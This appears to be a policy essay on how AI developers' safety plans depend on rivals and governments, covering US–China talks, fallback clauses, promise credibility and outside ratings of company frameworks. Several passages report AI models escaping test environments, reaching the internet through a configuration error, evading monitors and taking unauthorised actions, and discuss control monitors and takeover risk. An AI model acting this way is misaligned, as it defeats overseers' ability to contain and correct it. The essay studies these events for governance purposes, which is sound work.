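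There is a reasonable case for holding a lead even if no one uses it to slow down and work on safety. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. If the less careful developers reach each dangerous capability later, defenders have more time to prepare. This supports keeping Chinese developers behind, but American developers would still need a plan to make their own systems safe.

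### Theft and sabotage

A rival can quickly erase the leader's lead by stealing the weights of its newest model, though the rival still needs enough chips to run that model and to train the next one. If the leader slows down, its newest model stays near the frontier for longer, which gives thieves more time to steal it. The developer should therefore improve its security before it uses its lead to slow down.

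Sabotage threatens even a developer whose model weights are perfectly secure. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would act against a rival that approached dominance in AI. If the rival kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the resulting catastrophe might destroy them. They would therefore have a reason to stop the project first, through spying, cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

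A few weeks earlier, Wang had put it differently, telling Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

If the argument is right, the strategy partly defeats itself, because a larger lead gives the rival a stronger reason to attack. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. It may do so once the United States has one, but China would have the most reason to act shortly before then. An attack that set the United States back ten months would turn a seven-month lead into a three-month deficit.

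The threat is less certain than in nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is obvious, but nobody knows how to tell from outside that a training run is about to produce superintelligence, so a state could easily act too late or against the wrong target. A strike on American data centres would also risk war with a nuclear power. Covert sabotage is more plausible, since it is cheaper and easier to deny. A plan should at least state whether the developer could detect tampering with a training run, and how long it would take to recover.

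### Does the strategy create the race?

Critics argue that an open effort to stay ahead of China gives China a reason to hurry. The 2013 race model suggests how this could cancel the benefit of a lead. If all the competitors know each other's capabilities, a leader that doubles its lead takes no more precautions than before if its enmity towards the runner-up doubles too.

Chinese officials and commentators criticized Amodei's September essay, in which he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. Beijing called the talk of a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found it contradictory to ask China to cooperate on pacing while trying to widen the lead over it (Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026)). China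 Daily, a state newspaper, said the proposal was partly meant to blunt China's advance, and compared it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list.

Most of these comments appeared in state media, which would oppose export controls regardless of their merits. But China Daily also supported talks on AI safety, saying the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). This suggests that the critics objected more to Amodei's terms than to the idea of safety.

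In November, Amodei called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because it then has more to offer and less to fear. It also says, reasonably, that China was already spending heavily on AI and chips before the controls began.

The history of nuclear weapons gives limited support to the idea that a lead lets a country set terms. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries agreed to limit their strategic arsenals only in 1972, when they were roughly equal. AI may be different, since a leading country can share the benefits of AI more easily than it could share a bomb. But a plan that counts on China accepting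 American terms should explain why China would not respond as the Soviet Union did.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon or a loss of control would threaten everyone, but a closed group of states will struggle to verify what outsiders do and to win their acceptance. This objection seems right for a permanent arrangement, but it is weaker against a coalition that democracies use to agree on standards among themselves before approaching China.

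### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and China held an AI dialogue in 2024, under President Biden. The current dialogue began in their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first talk on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In the announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue.

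Both texts included a promise of another exchange in or by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He said they were still establishing the incident channel. It is unclear whether a formal session took place that month.

Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting includes this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's official news agency reported more loosely that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control"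 (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

So far, the dialogue has produced a planned warning channel, an intention to compare testing methods and an unwritten understanding about weapons. A prompt warning might stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But neither side has agreed to limit how capable its models become or to let the other inspect anything. A plan can count on the dialogue as a place to negotiate, but it can't yet treat Chinese restraint as likely. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting and the talks continued, which is modest evidence for Amodei's view that chip restrictions and negotiation are compatible.

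### What each side would need to verify

Amodei thinks an agreement with China must either have strong verification or be so limited that breaking it would not give the cheater a decisive military advantage. The options he described, which Kumari lists from narrow to broad, are banning certain dangerous uses, testing models for acute risks, creating a global standards body, and limiting how fast AI improves itself. Amodei considers a general limit on the pace of AI much harder, because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

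IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them. Large training runs need big data centres with a lot of electricity, so the sites are probably easy to find. Showing what the chips are doing is harder, because the same data centre can train a new model or serve customers, and neither country will want the other's inspectors near its model weights or military work.

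The size of the lead affects how good the verification has to be. Suppose both countries agree to go at half speed when the United States is seven months ahead. If China secretly returns to full speed and nobody notices for six months, it gains three months, and the United States is still four months ahead. If the United States cheats for six months instead, its lead grows to ten months.

The leader can therefore accept slower and less reliable inspections than the follower can. A larger American lead makes an agreement safer for the United States but riskier for China, which would have to trust a rival that could pull even further ahead before anyone noticed. Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate, but this added risk is a reason to expect China to be less willing. If a developer's plan ends in an agreement with China, it should state how large the American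 lead would be at that point and what the United States would let Chinese inspectors see to offset the risk to China.

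## Writing the fallback for when coordination fails

Company A's plan needs a fallback in case talks with China produce nothing, Congress passes no law, or its two rivals do not sign. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that developers' policies assume prevention will work, and that nobody knows how the major companies would behave once their own internal triggers fired. It recommends that labs, infrastructure operators and regulators share their if-then reasoning with each other in advance, which takes few resources and doesn't need a global agreement. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* asks companies to publish what they will do if a step in the main plan fails. It also calls for laws that require a plan for each of several possible futures, such as different speeds of AI progress.

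### Five options

| Fallback | Cost to the developer | Effect if rivals carry on | How the developer could quietly drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop regardless | Most of its revenue, staff and influence | Removes the risk from its future models only | Train a new model and call it an update |
| Slow down within its lead | Up to the whole lead | A few extra months for safety work | Decide that rivals are closer than they are |
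| Continue with weaker safeguards and disclose the risk | Little money, but a higher chance of causing a disaster | None, unless someone acts on the warning | Publish later, shorter or more heavily redacted reports |
| Turn staff and money to safety research or advocacy | Worse service for customers, or slower progress | Methods that rivals can use too | Move people and chips back for a product launch |
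| Join another project | Its independence, and the staff who won't move | One competitor fewer | Never find a project that is careful enough |

A developer that promises to stop has to specify what it will stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running existing models. Halting training removes only the first danger. If Company A stopped training in March, a model it finished in January could still cause an accident in June.

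Fudenberg and Koh give a simple rule for slowing down while in the lead. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A plan could use this rule almost unchanged, but the company estimates the rival's position itself and can resume sooner by judging the rival to be closer. An outside evaluator could make the estimate instead, or the plan could fix the length of the pause in advance.

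It is hard to say when a developer should use its lead to pause for safety research. If AI triples the speed of that research shortly before superintelligence, four months of work then would achieve as much as a year of work today. But the developer has to reach that point without losing control of its models, and it needs some lead left for the stage after that. It can also use what it learns early to protect every later model. I expect most companies to wait too long, because they can keep planning to pause in a few months without giving anything up.

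Disclosure is the easiest option, so a company under pressure will probably choose it. It reduces risk only if somebody reads the report and acts on it, so the plan should name the official who will receive the report.

Moving resources to safety research may deserve more attention than it gets, because the developer can do it without giving up any of its lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that spends 50 percent of its computing power on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on customers. If the extra safety work uses customers' computing power, each new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14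 percent. The lab does best by doing much of this safety work early.

These figures depend on a guess about how productive safety research is. The model also has only one lab, so it leaves out customers who would switch to a rival if their service got worse. Still, a developer that says competition prevents it from doing more safety research should explain why it can't divert computing power from serving customers.

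This option is also easy to abandon. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to making superintelligence safe, over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Jan Leike, the team's former co-lead, said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A company can put off a four-year total until the last year, so a plan should promise a share for each quarter and have an outsider confirm it was delivered.

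Joining another project is the only one of the five options that needs someone else's consent, so it adds another dependence to the plan. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, but none has done so. A developer can do a smaller version alone by giving its safety methods to whichever company overtakes it, though a careless company may not use methods that slow it down.

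### Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts strategies by how much others are willing to do, and also describes a Plan E for when hardly anyone is trying.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
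| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | No real lead, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can test them. The ranking is more believable than the numbers because it mostly depends on which plan has more time and more people who care.

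The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A in detail. In its scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it.

Losing something its plan depends on usually moves a developer down this table. Suppose the plan counts on the US government to secure two years for safety work, and the government does nothing. If the developer has a four-month lead, it now has a sixth of the time it planned for. It can't do all the planned research six times faster, so it should rank the research in advance and state in the fallback what it will drop. Otherwise its staff will use up some of the four months deciding.

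Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, even though Plan A is much safer. The reason is roughly that work on a plan helps only if its conditions come about. With invented numbers, if the world has a 5 percent chance of cooperating enough for Plan A, making Plan A ten percentage points safer lowers the overall risk by half a point. The same improvement to a Plan D that is 40 percent likely lowers it by four points. This doesn't count work that makes cooperation more likely, which could be worth more.

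Plan D is the hardest to write into a company document, because it assumes the company's leaders don't care much about the risk. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers what a few worried employees could achieve at such a company. They could gather evidence of the risk, put safety measures in place and do alignment research. Everything they do has to be cheap, use little computing power and cause colleagues little trouble, or the company will reverse it. Shlegeris thinks such a group could still reduce the risk substantially, especially with outside help and research it can export.

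A board that cares about safety can prepare for Plan D by protecting its safety team before it loses interest or control. It could guarantee the team a small fixed share of computing power, access to the monitoring records and the right to publish evidence of danger. Outside researchers can help by preparing safety tools that ten people could install in a week.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI say they would stop

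Amodei wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks people can build it safely, or of why Anthropic would notice if they couldn't and then stop.

The condition is also very narrow. Anthropic could conclude that its next model is dangerous but still believe that safe AI is possible with better methods, in which case the promise, taken literally, would not apply. The word "we" is ambiguous, since it could mean Amodei, the board or most of the staff, and they may disagree.

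OpenAI wants every frontier lab to match its promise never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control, but it gave no test for when control is at stake. It did propose that the first capability threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, which an evaluator could measure. But it left "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and society has no way to order OpenAI to stop.

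Altman has stated a more useful condition than Amodei's remark. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will remain under human control. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is. A company following Amodei's remark would then carry on, because it hasn't concluded that safe AI is impossible, while one following Altman's would not start training until it had made its case. Someone outside the company would still have to judge whether the case was strong.

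OpenAI's best-specified stopping rule covers something much smaller. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring tools trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert about a model's activity within 30 minutes. The deadline is clear, and nobody needs the courage to order the pause. The same design would work for a missed signature or a failed safety test.

### What developers did alone in 2026

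OpenAI paused training twice within two months. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it suspended some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

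The second pause was worthwhile. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to have escaped while evading its monitors. Earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. So OpenAI decided alone when it was safe to resume.

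Anthropic paused some training over the summer after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back. Criteria are better than a fixed date because a team can't just wait for the pause to end, although Anthropic wrote these criteria itself.

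Anthropic's later delay is stronger evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and promised to extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Anthropic didn't publish how much improvement it would require to start in January.

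Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model works on its successors is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. How much progress a developer loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the old one does half as much work in the meantime, so the developer loses a week of progress in a 14-day wait and 45 days in a 90-day wait. If the new model is only a tenth faster, the developer loses little more than a day in a 14-day wait. A company can therefore promise a waiting period now and lose almost nothing, but the promise will be tested once AI starts improving itself quickly and waiting means a longer delay.

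Both companies survived these pauses, which is some evidence against the claim that any company showing restraint alone would be ruined. OpenAI did not quantify the competitive harm from its September pause. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei announced the waiting period, but were up about 8 percent at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, though a single morning's trading proves very little.

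The pauses were also short. Greenblatt's range for Plan C starts at two months. OpenAI paused for 11 days, less than a fifth of that, and Anthropic paused for six weeks, about two-thirds of it. Neither company stopped all its work, and both kept releasing advanced models during the year. A few weeks is too short to show whether a rival would use the time to overtake a cautious developer, or how much market share that developer would lose over a year, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also raises.

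A more important limit is that most of this work had a clear end point. Engineers can work through a list of security flaws until it is empty. If a developer paused because it couldn't tell whether its model was deceiving it, nobody would know how long it would take to find out. No company has stopped for a reason like that while a close rival carried on, so we can't tell from the events of 2026 whether one would.

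### A model fallback clause

A fallback may contain promises that turn out to be incompatible. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company's existential risk to, for example, 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. That would still add up to about 17 percent over 18 months. A company that accepts such a limit might also promise its government that it won't fall more than a year behind its normal schedule, but staying under the limit could require a longer delay.

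*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how these promises can conflict. In its main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. The lab has 30 months in total, and gaining that knowledge would take at least 17 months with all its computing power on safety. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, it would take at least 34 months, and the lab would have to break one of its promises. The clause should therefore state which promise the lab would break.

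The clause below is for Company A, which needed Companies B and C to sign a training limit by 1 March 2027. The numbers are examples.

1. This fallback starts on 2 March 2027 unless both B and C have signed. If either later breaks the limit, it starts within seven days of our learning this. It needs no further approval.
2. From 1 to 30 April, we will start no training run larger than our largest so far. We will extend this a month at a time while B or C does the same.
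3. Until 30 September, we will spend at least 20 percent of our computing power each month on safety research. We will take any increase from customer services first.
4. Whatever our rivals do, we will monitor every training run and all internal use of our models, keep at least our present protection for model weights, and wait 14 days before a new model works on its successor.
5. Each month, our outside evaluator will secretly plant 100 attempts at sabotage or escape. If our monitors catch fewer than 90, we will stop all capability training and all internal use of our newest model until we pass two monthly tests in a row. The evaluator will publish every result.
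6. Only the board's safety committee can change paragraphs 2 and 3, by a majority vote and after reading the evaluator's written opinion. The chief executive can make them stricter but not weaker. Nobody can weaken paragraphs 4 and 5 before 30 September, and the committee will renew or replace them by that date.
7. If these promises conflict with our schedule, the schedule gives way, even if B or C overtakes us.
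8. We will announce the start of this fallback within two days and lower our published chance of a safe outcome to 50 percent. We will publish any change 14 days before it takes effect, with the reasons.

Paragraph 5 requires two passes because it is too easy to pass once by luck. A monitor that really catches 85 percent of attempts would pass a single test about one time in ten, so a company that could retake the test at will would soon pass. The same monitor would pass two in a row only about one time in 100. A monitor that catches 95 percent would fail a monthly test only about one time in 90, so Company A has a good reason to aim well above the minimum.

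## Judging whether a plan's dependences are credible

Company A has promised to keep its monitoring even if B or C overtakes it. Anyone assessing its plan has to decide whether to believe that promise, and whether B, C and the government inspectors will do what the plan depends on.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed promises like this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet, but the kidnapper can't believe him, because once the victim is free, he gains nothing by staying silent. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, such as a shameful secret, so that the victim still has a reason to stay silent after his release.

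A promise is credible if whoever made it will still want to keep it when it falls due, or will have no choice. Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if its maker will later prefer to break it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer promises to pause for three months if a model fails a safety test. When it makes the promise, a pause would cost it $1 billion in lost sales, and breaking the promise would cost it $4 billion in lawsuits, departing staff and lost trust. Two years later, the company has grown and the same pause would cost $12 billion, while breaking the promise would still cost $4 billion. Outsiders should no longer expect the company to pause, even if its directors are as sincere as ever.

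The developer could have deposited $10 billion with a trustee, who would give the money away if the company broke its word. Breaking the promise would then cost $14 billion, more than the pause would cost. The developer could also have let an outside evaluator order the pause. Schelling also suggested splitting a big promise into a series of small ones. A three-week pause would cost a little under $3 billion, so the developer would keep that promise, and perhaps the next one, as long as breaking any of them would still cost the full $4 billion.

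### Six tests

The competitors and governments that a safety plan depends on may not have promised to do anything. An assessor therefore needs to know how likely they are to act, and whether the developer will keep its own promises if they don't. These six questions cover both.

1. **Does the developer name the dependence?** It should state who must do what, and by when. Otherwise it can decide afterwards what it was waiting for, and its own promise never clearly falls due.
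2. **Does it give a likelihood?** A range with reasons is enough.
3. **Would anyone notice a failure in time?** If it takes three months to discover that a rival has broken a limit and four months to put the fallback into effect, the breach has to happen at least seven months before the danger.
4. **Is the developer working to secure it?** A company that really wants others to act will usually spend money or effort on persuading them. If it doesn't, the condition may be an excuse.
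5. **Is there a fallback?** The developer should state what it will do if the others don't act.
6. **Would abandoning its promises be costly?** The developer should lose more by dropping them than by keeping them, or somebody else should be able to enforce them.

The assessor should ask these questions about each dependence the plan would fail without, answer "yes", "partly" or "no", and give a reason from the documents in force. It helps if two people do this separately and then discuss where they disagree. An interview with a chief executive can count as evidence on the fourth question, which is about effort, but not on the others, because a company can easily disown a remark.

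The sixth test should allow developers to change their promises. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it thought the old one could force it into a long and useless pause. A developer can pass if changes are slow and public, and need the approval of someone who doesn't profit from them.

### How five developers do

The table covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and later company statements, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 and Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (both from April 2026), and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. The marks for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based mostly on summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which go up to 3 June, so an assessor should check those marks against any newer version.

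| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named? | Partly. States what the industry must do, but names no company or government | Partly. Admits it doesn't know rivals' standards, but not which rivals matter | No. Dropped its sentence about other organisations | No. May revise safeguards as "industry practices evolve", without specifying whose | No. Sets out nothing that others must do |
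| Likelihood? | No. Reports slow progress in Washington, but gives no estimate | No. Proposes common limits, but doesn't estimate the chance of agreement | No. Has named nothing to estimate | No. Has named nothing to estimate |
| Noticed in time? | Partly. Its Risk Reports can compare rivals' safeguards, but others have no deadline | No. Says it can't tell whether rivals meet comparable standards | No. Gives no date or event to watch for | No. Compares its models' performance with similar models, but not rivals' safeguards | No. Gives no date or event to watch for |
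| Working on it? | Yes. Proposed principles for a law and admitted evaluators first | Yes. Published its perplexity scores and proposed common limits | Partly. Its chief executive would support a pause, but only if everyone else paused | No. Its chief executive sees no need for the industry to slow down | No. Musk agreed with Amodei, but promised nothing |
| Fallback? | Partly. Has safeguards it will keep alone, but no firm promise for a close, careless rival | Partly. Would halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but could lower them if a rival did less | Partly. Releases a model only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, but no longer promises to pause | Partly. Promises mitigations, but no longer promises to stop | No. Has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision on release |
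| Costly to abandon? | Partly. Needs approval from its board and Trust if marginal risk is decisive, but can rewrite the policy | Partly. Must announce any relaxation, and a board committee can reverse decisions, but it can rewrite the framework | No. Doesn't identify who can halt a release, and has no audit | No. One executive approves releases, and there is no audit | No. Names no decision-maker or auditor |

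Adding up these marks would be misleading. A company that doesn't name a dependence can hardly give its likelihood or a date for noticing its failure, so it loses three marks for one omission.

The first "no" can also be harmless, because a company that promises only to make its own models safe has no dependences to name. That excuse is less convincing for these companies because they are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people. The Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy from any of the five for keeping such AI under control. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have rules for individual models but no published plan beyond them, so they don't seem to have a plan that works without others.

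OpenAI and Anthropic each get a "yes" for effort because they have done something specific that their competitors could copy, which is more than the other three have done. Some readers will still find these marks too generous. OpenAI has called for international standards that would solve collective action problems, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, but the Future of Life Institute thinks OpenAI's positions on legislation don't match its stated commitments. Anthropic backed a federal bill much weaker than the law Amodei describes.

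No company meets the likelihood criterion, which would be the easiest to meet. Anthropic could add one sentence to its policy estimating how likely the industry is to follow its recommendations by a certain date. It must already have some idea, since its reason for rewriting the policy was that it didn't expect enough help in time.

California's framework law and the White House Accord apply to all five companies, so neither affects the marks. The law also adds little to the cost of breaking a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. A developer can also avoid the fine by weakening its framework first, provided it publishes the change and a justification within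 30 days. Illinois goes further and requires a yearly independent audit, which would make a breach harder to hide.

### What outside assessments measure

At SaferAI, a nonprofit that examines how AI companies manage risk, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its decisions. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 percent (absent) to 100 percent (exemplary). They gave phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm promises. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

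Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42, an AI developer in Abu Dhabi, with 24. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and the median was 18. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent. The gap between the combined best practices and the median score is widest in governance, at 75 percent versus 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. An assessor can therefore be strict about the sixth test, since companies could make their promises harder to abandon by copying one another. In risk analysis, the best practices add up to only 28 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. An assessor can therefore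 accept a rough range on the second test, but should still expect an estimate.

The study scores what companies have written and can't show whether they do it. None of its four groups covers what a developer expects of competitors or governments, but Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken everyone's standards over time. They also conclude that the commitments are so vague that outsiders struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

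The AI Safety Index is broader. For its July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded each area from A to F, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

The lowest marks were for existential safety, which covers a company's safety research, support for outside researchers, monitoring of internal use, and strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.

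| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

In the previous edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, according to The Independent. The rise to D+ is too small to mean much, especially as the panel has since gained a member. The institute publishes only average grades, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. One indicator is also based on whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, so the grades partly reflect agreement with a particular policy.

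The Index doesn't grade dependence on others either. Its indicator for existential safety strategy excludes documents that mainly advise other actors, such as governments, though companies often reveal in these documents what they need from those actors. A separate indicator covers companies' lobbying on safety laws, which is close to the fourth test. The Index also found that none of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the chance that its control or alignment methods would fail. Without one, a developer can't calculate how much its overall risk depends on anyone else.

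The introduction to the Index comes closer to addressing these dependences than the grades do. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None had promised to act first, and the proposals didn't settle what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. The institute could easily turn that passage into an indicator.

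Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This seems too strong, because weakening a promise to stop is different from planning to go ahead, and the companies' frameworks still require safeguards. But his remark shows how a knowledgeable reader may interpret a promise that has become conditional.

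### How voluntary promises have fared

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Most signatories kept their promise to publish a framework, though some were late. Stelling and colleagues count 12 signatories with a framework and six without one, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published one by June 2026, more than two years after the summit.

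xAI's record shows why publication isn't enough. It released a draft framework in February 2025 with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and it did so without the model card it had promised. The final framework, in August, no longer contained those capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them, but a company that expected to cross its own thresholds would have had a reason to.

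The promise to stop has weakened at other companies too. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development if it lacked the right safeguards. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and the third contains no such commitment. Meta's first framework had the instruction "Stop" for models at its highest risk level, but Meta replaced it with "Develop with Mitigations" in the April 2026 version. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

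Altman's pledge on outside evaluators, made in September 2026, fared better. That month, OpenAI announced that outside organisations could assess its models during training, internal use and release, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, though on narrower terms than Anthropic's.

This record fits Schelling's theory fairly well. Publishing a document or admitting evaluators is much easier for a company than halting a product, and companies have mostly kept the easy promises and rewritten the hard ones before they fell due. There are only a few cases, though, and some of the early promises may simply have been badly designed. Companies can also do more than they promised, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November 2026 although its policy doesn't seem to have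 required a delay. A company that makes a weak promise may therefore still act carefully, so an assessor has to judge it on something other than the promise.

### Can a plan rest on unstated coordination?

Suppose a developer claims that following its plan for safe superintelligence will probably avoid a catastrophe, but the published plan doesn't mention that it works only if rivals slow down. Readers who don't know this condition can't estimate how likely it is to hold, watch for its failure or ask what would happen then, so they have no good reason to believe the claim. The plan might still work, but only if rivals slow down, which the developer gave nobody a reason to expect. Leaving the condition out also lets the developer blame a rival for any promise it breaks.

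A missing fallback makes the developer's claim even harder to judge. Company A published a 90 percent chance of a safe outcome if its conditions hold and 50 percent if they don't. Readers who accept those two figures can conclude that the overall chance is at least 50 percent, even if they give no weight to the company's forecasts about its rivals. If a developer gives only the 90 percent, readers can't tell whether the chance is 50 percent or 5 percent when the conditions fail.

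The best defence of such a plan is that nobody can secure coordination in advance. Rivals won't bind themselves to one company's plan, and governments rarely sign treaties about systems that don't exist yet. If a plan counted as a plan only once everyone had agreed to it, no developer could have one. An incomplete plan may also do some good. In the earlier example, one developer's caution cut the total risk from 19 to 11.8 percent without help from its rival.

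That is a good reason for a developer that is going to build anyway to take precautions. But whether it should build at all depends on how its rivals would respond if it stopped, and readers can't judge that from a plan that doesn't mention rivals.

The defence also rebuts a claim that isn't part of the objection, namely that a plan can't be credible if it depends on people the developer doesn't control. A hospital's fire plan depends on a fire brigade that the hospital doesn't control, but the plan is credible because the hospital has written down whom to call, knows roughly how long the engines take and has trained its staff to move patients if the engines are late. If the town had no fire brigade and the plan didn't mention that, the plan wouldn't be credible, even though the hospital's extinguishers would still put out small fires.

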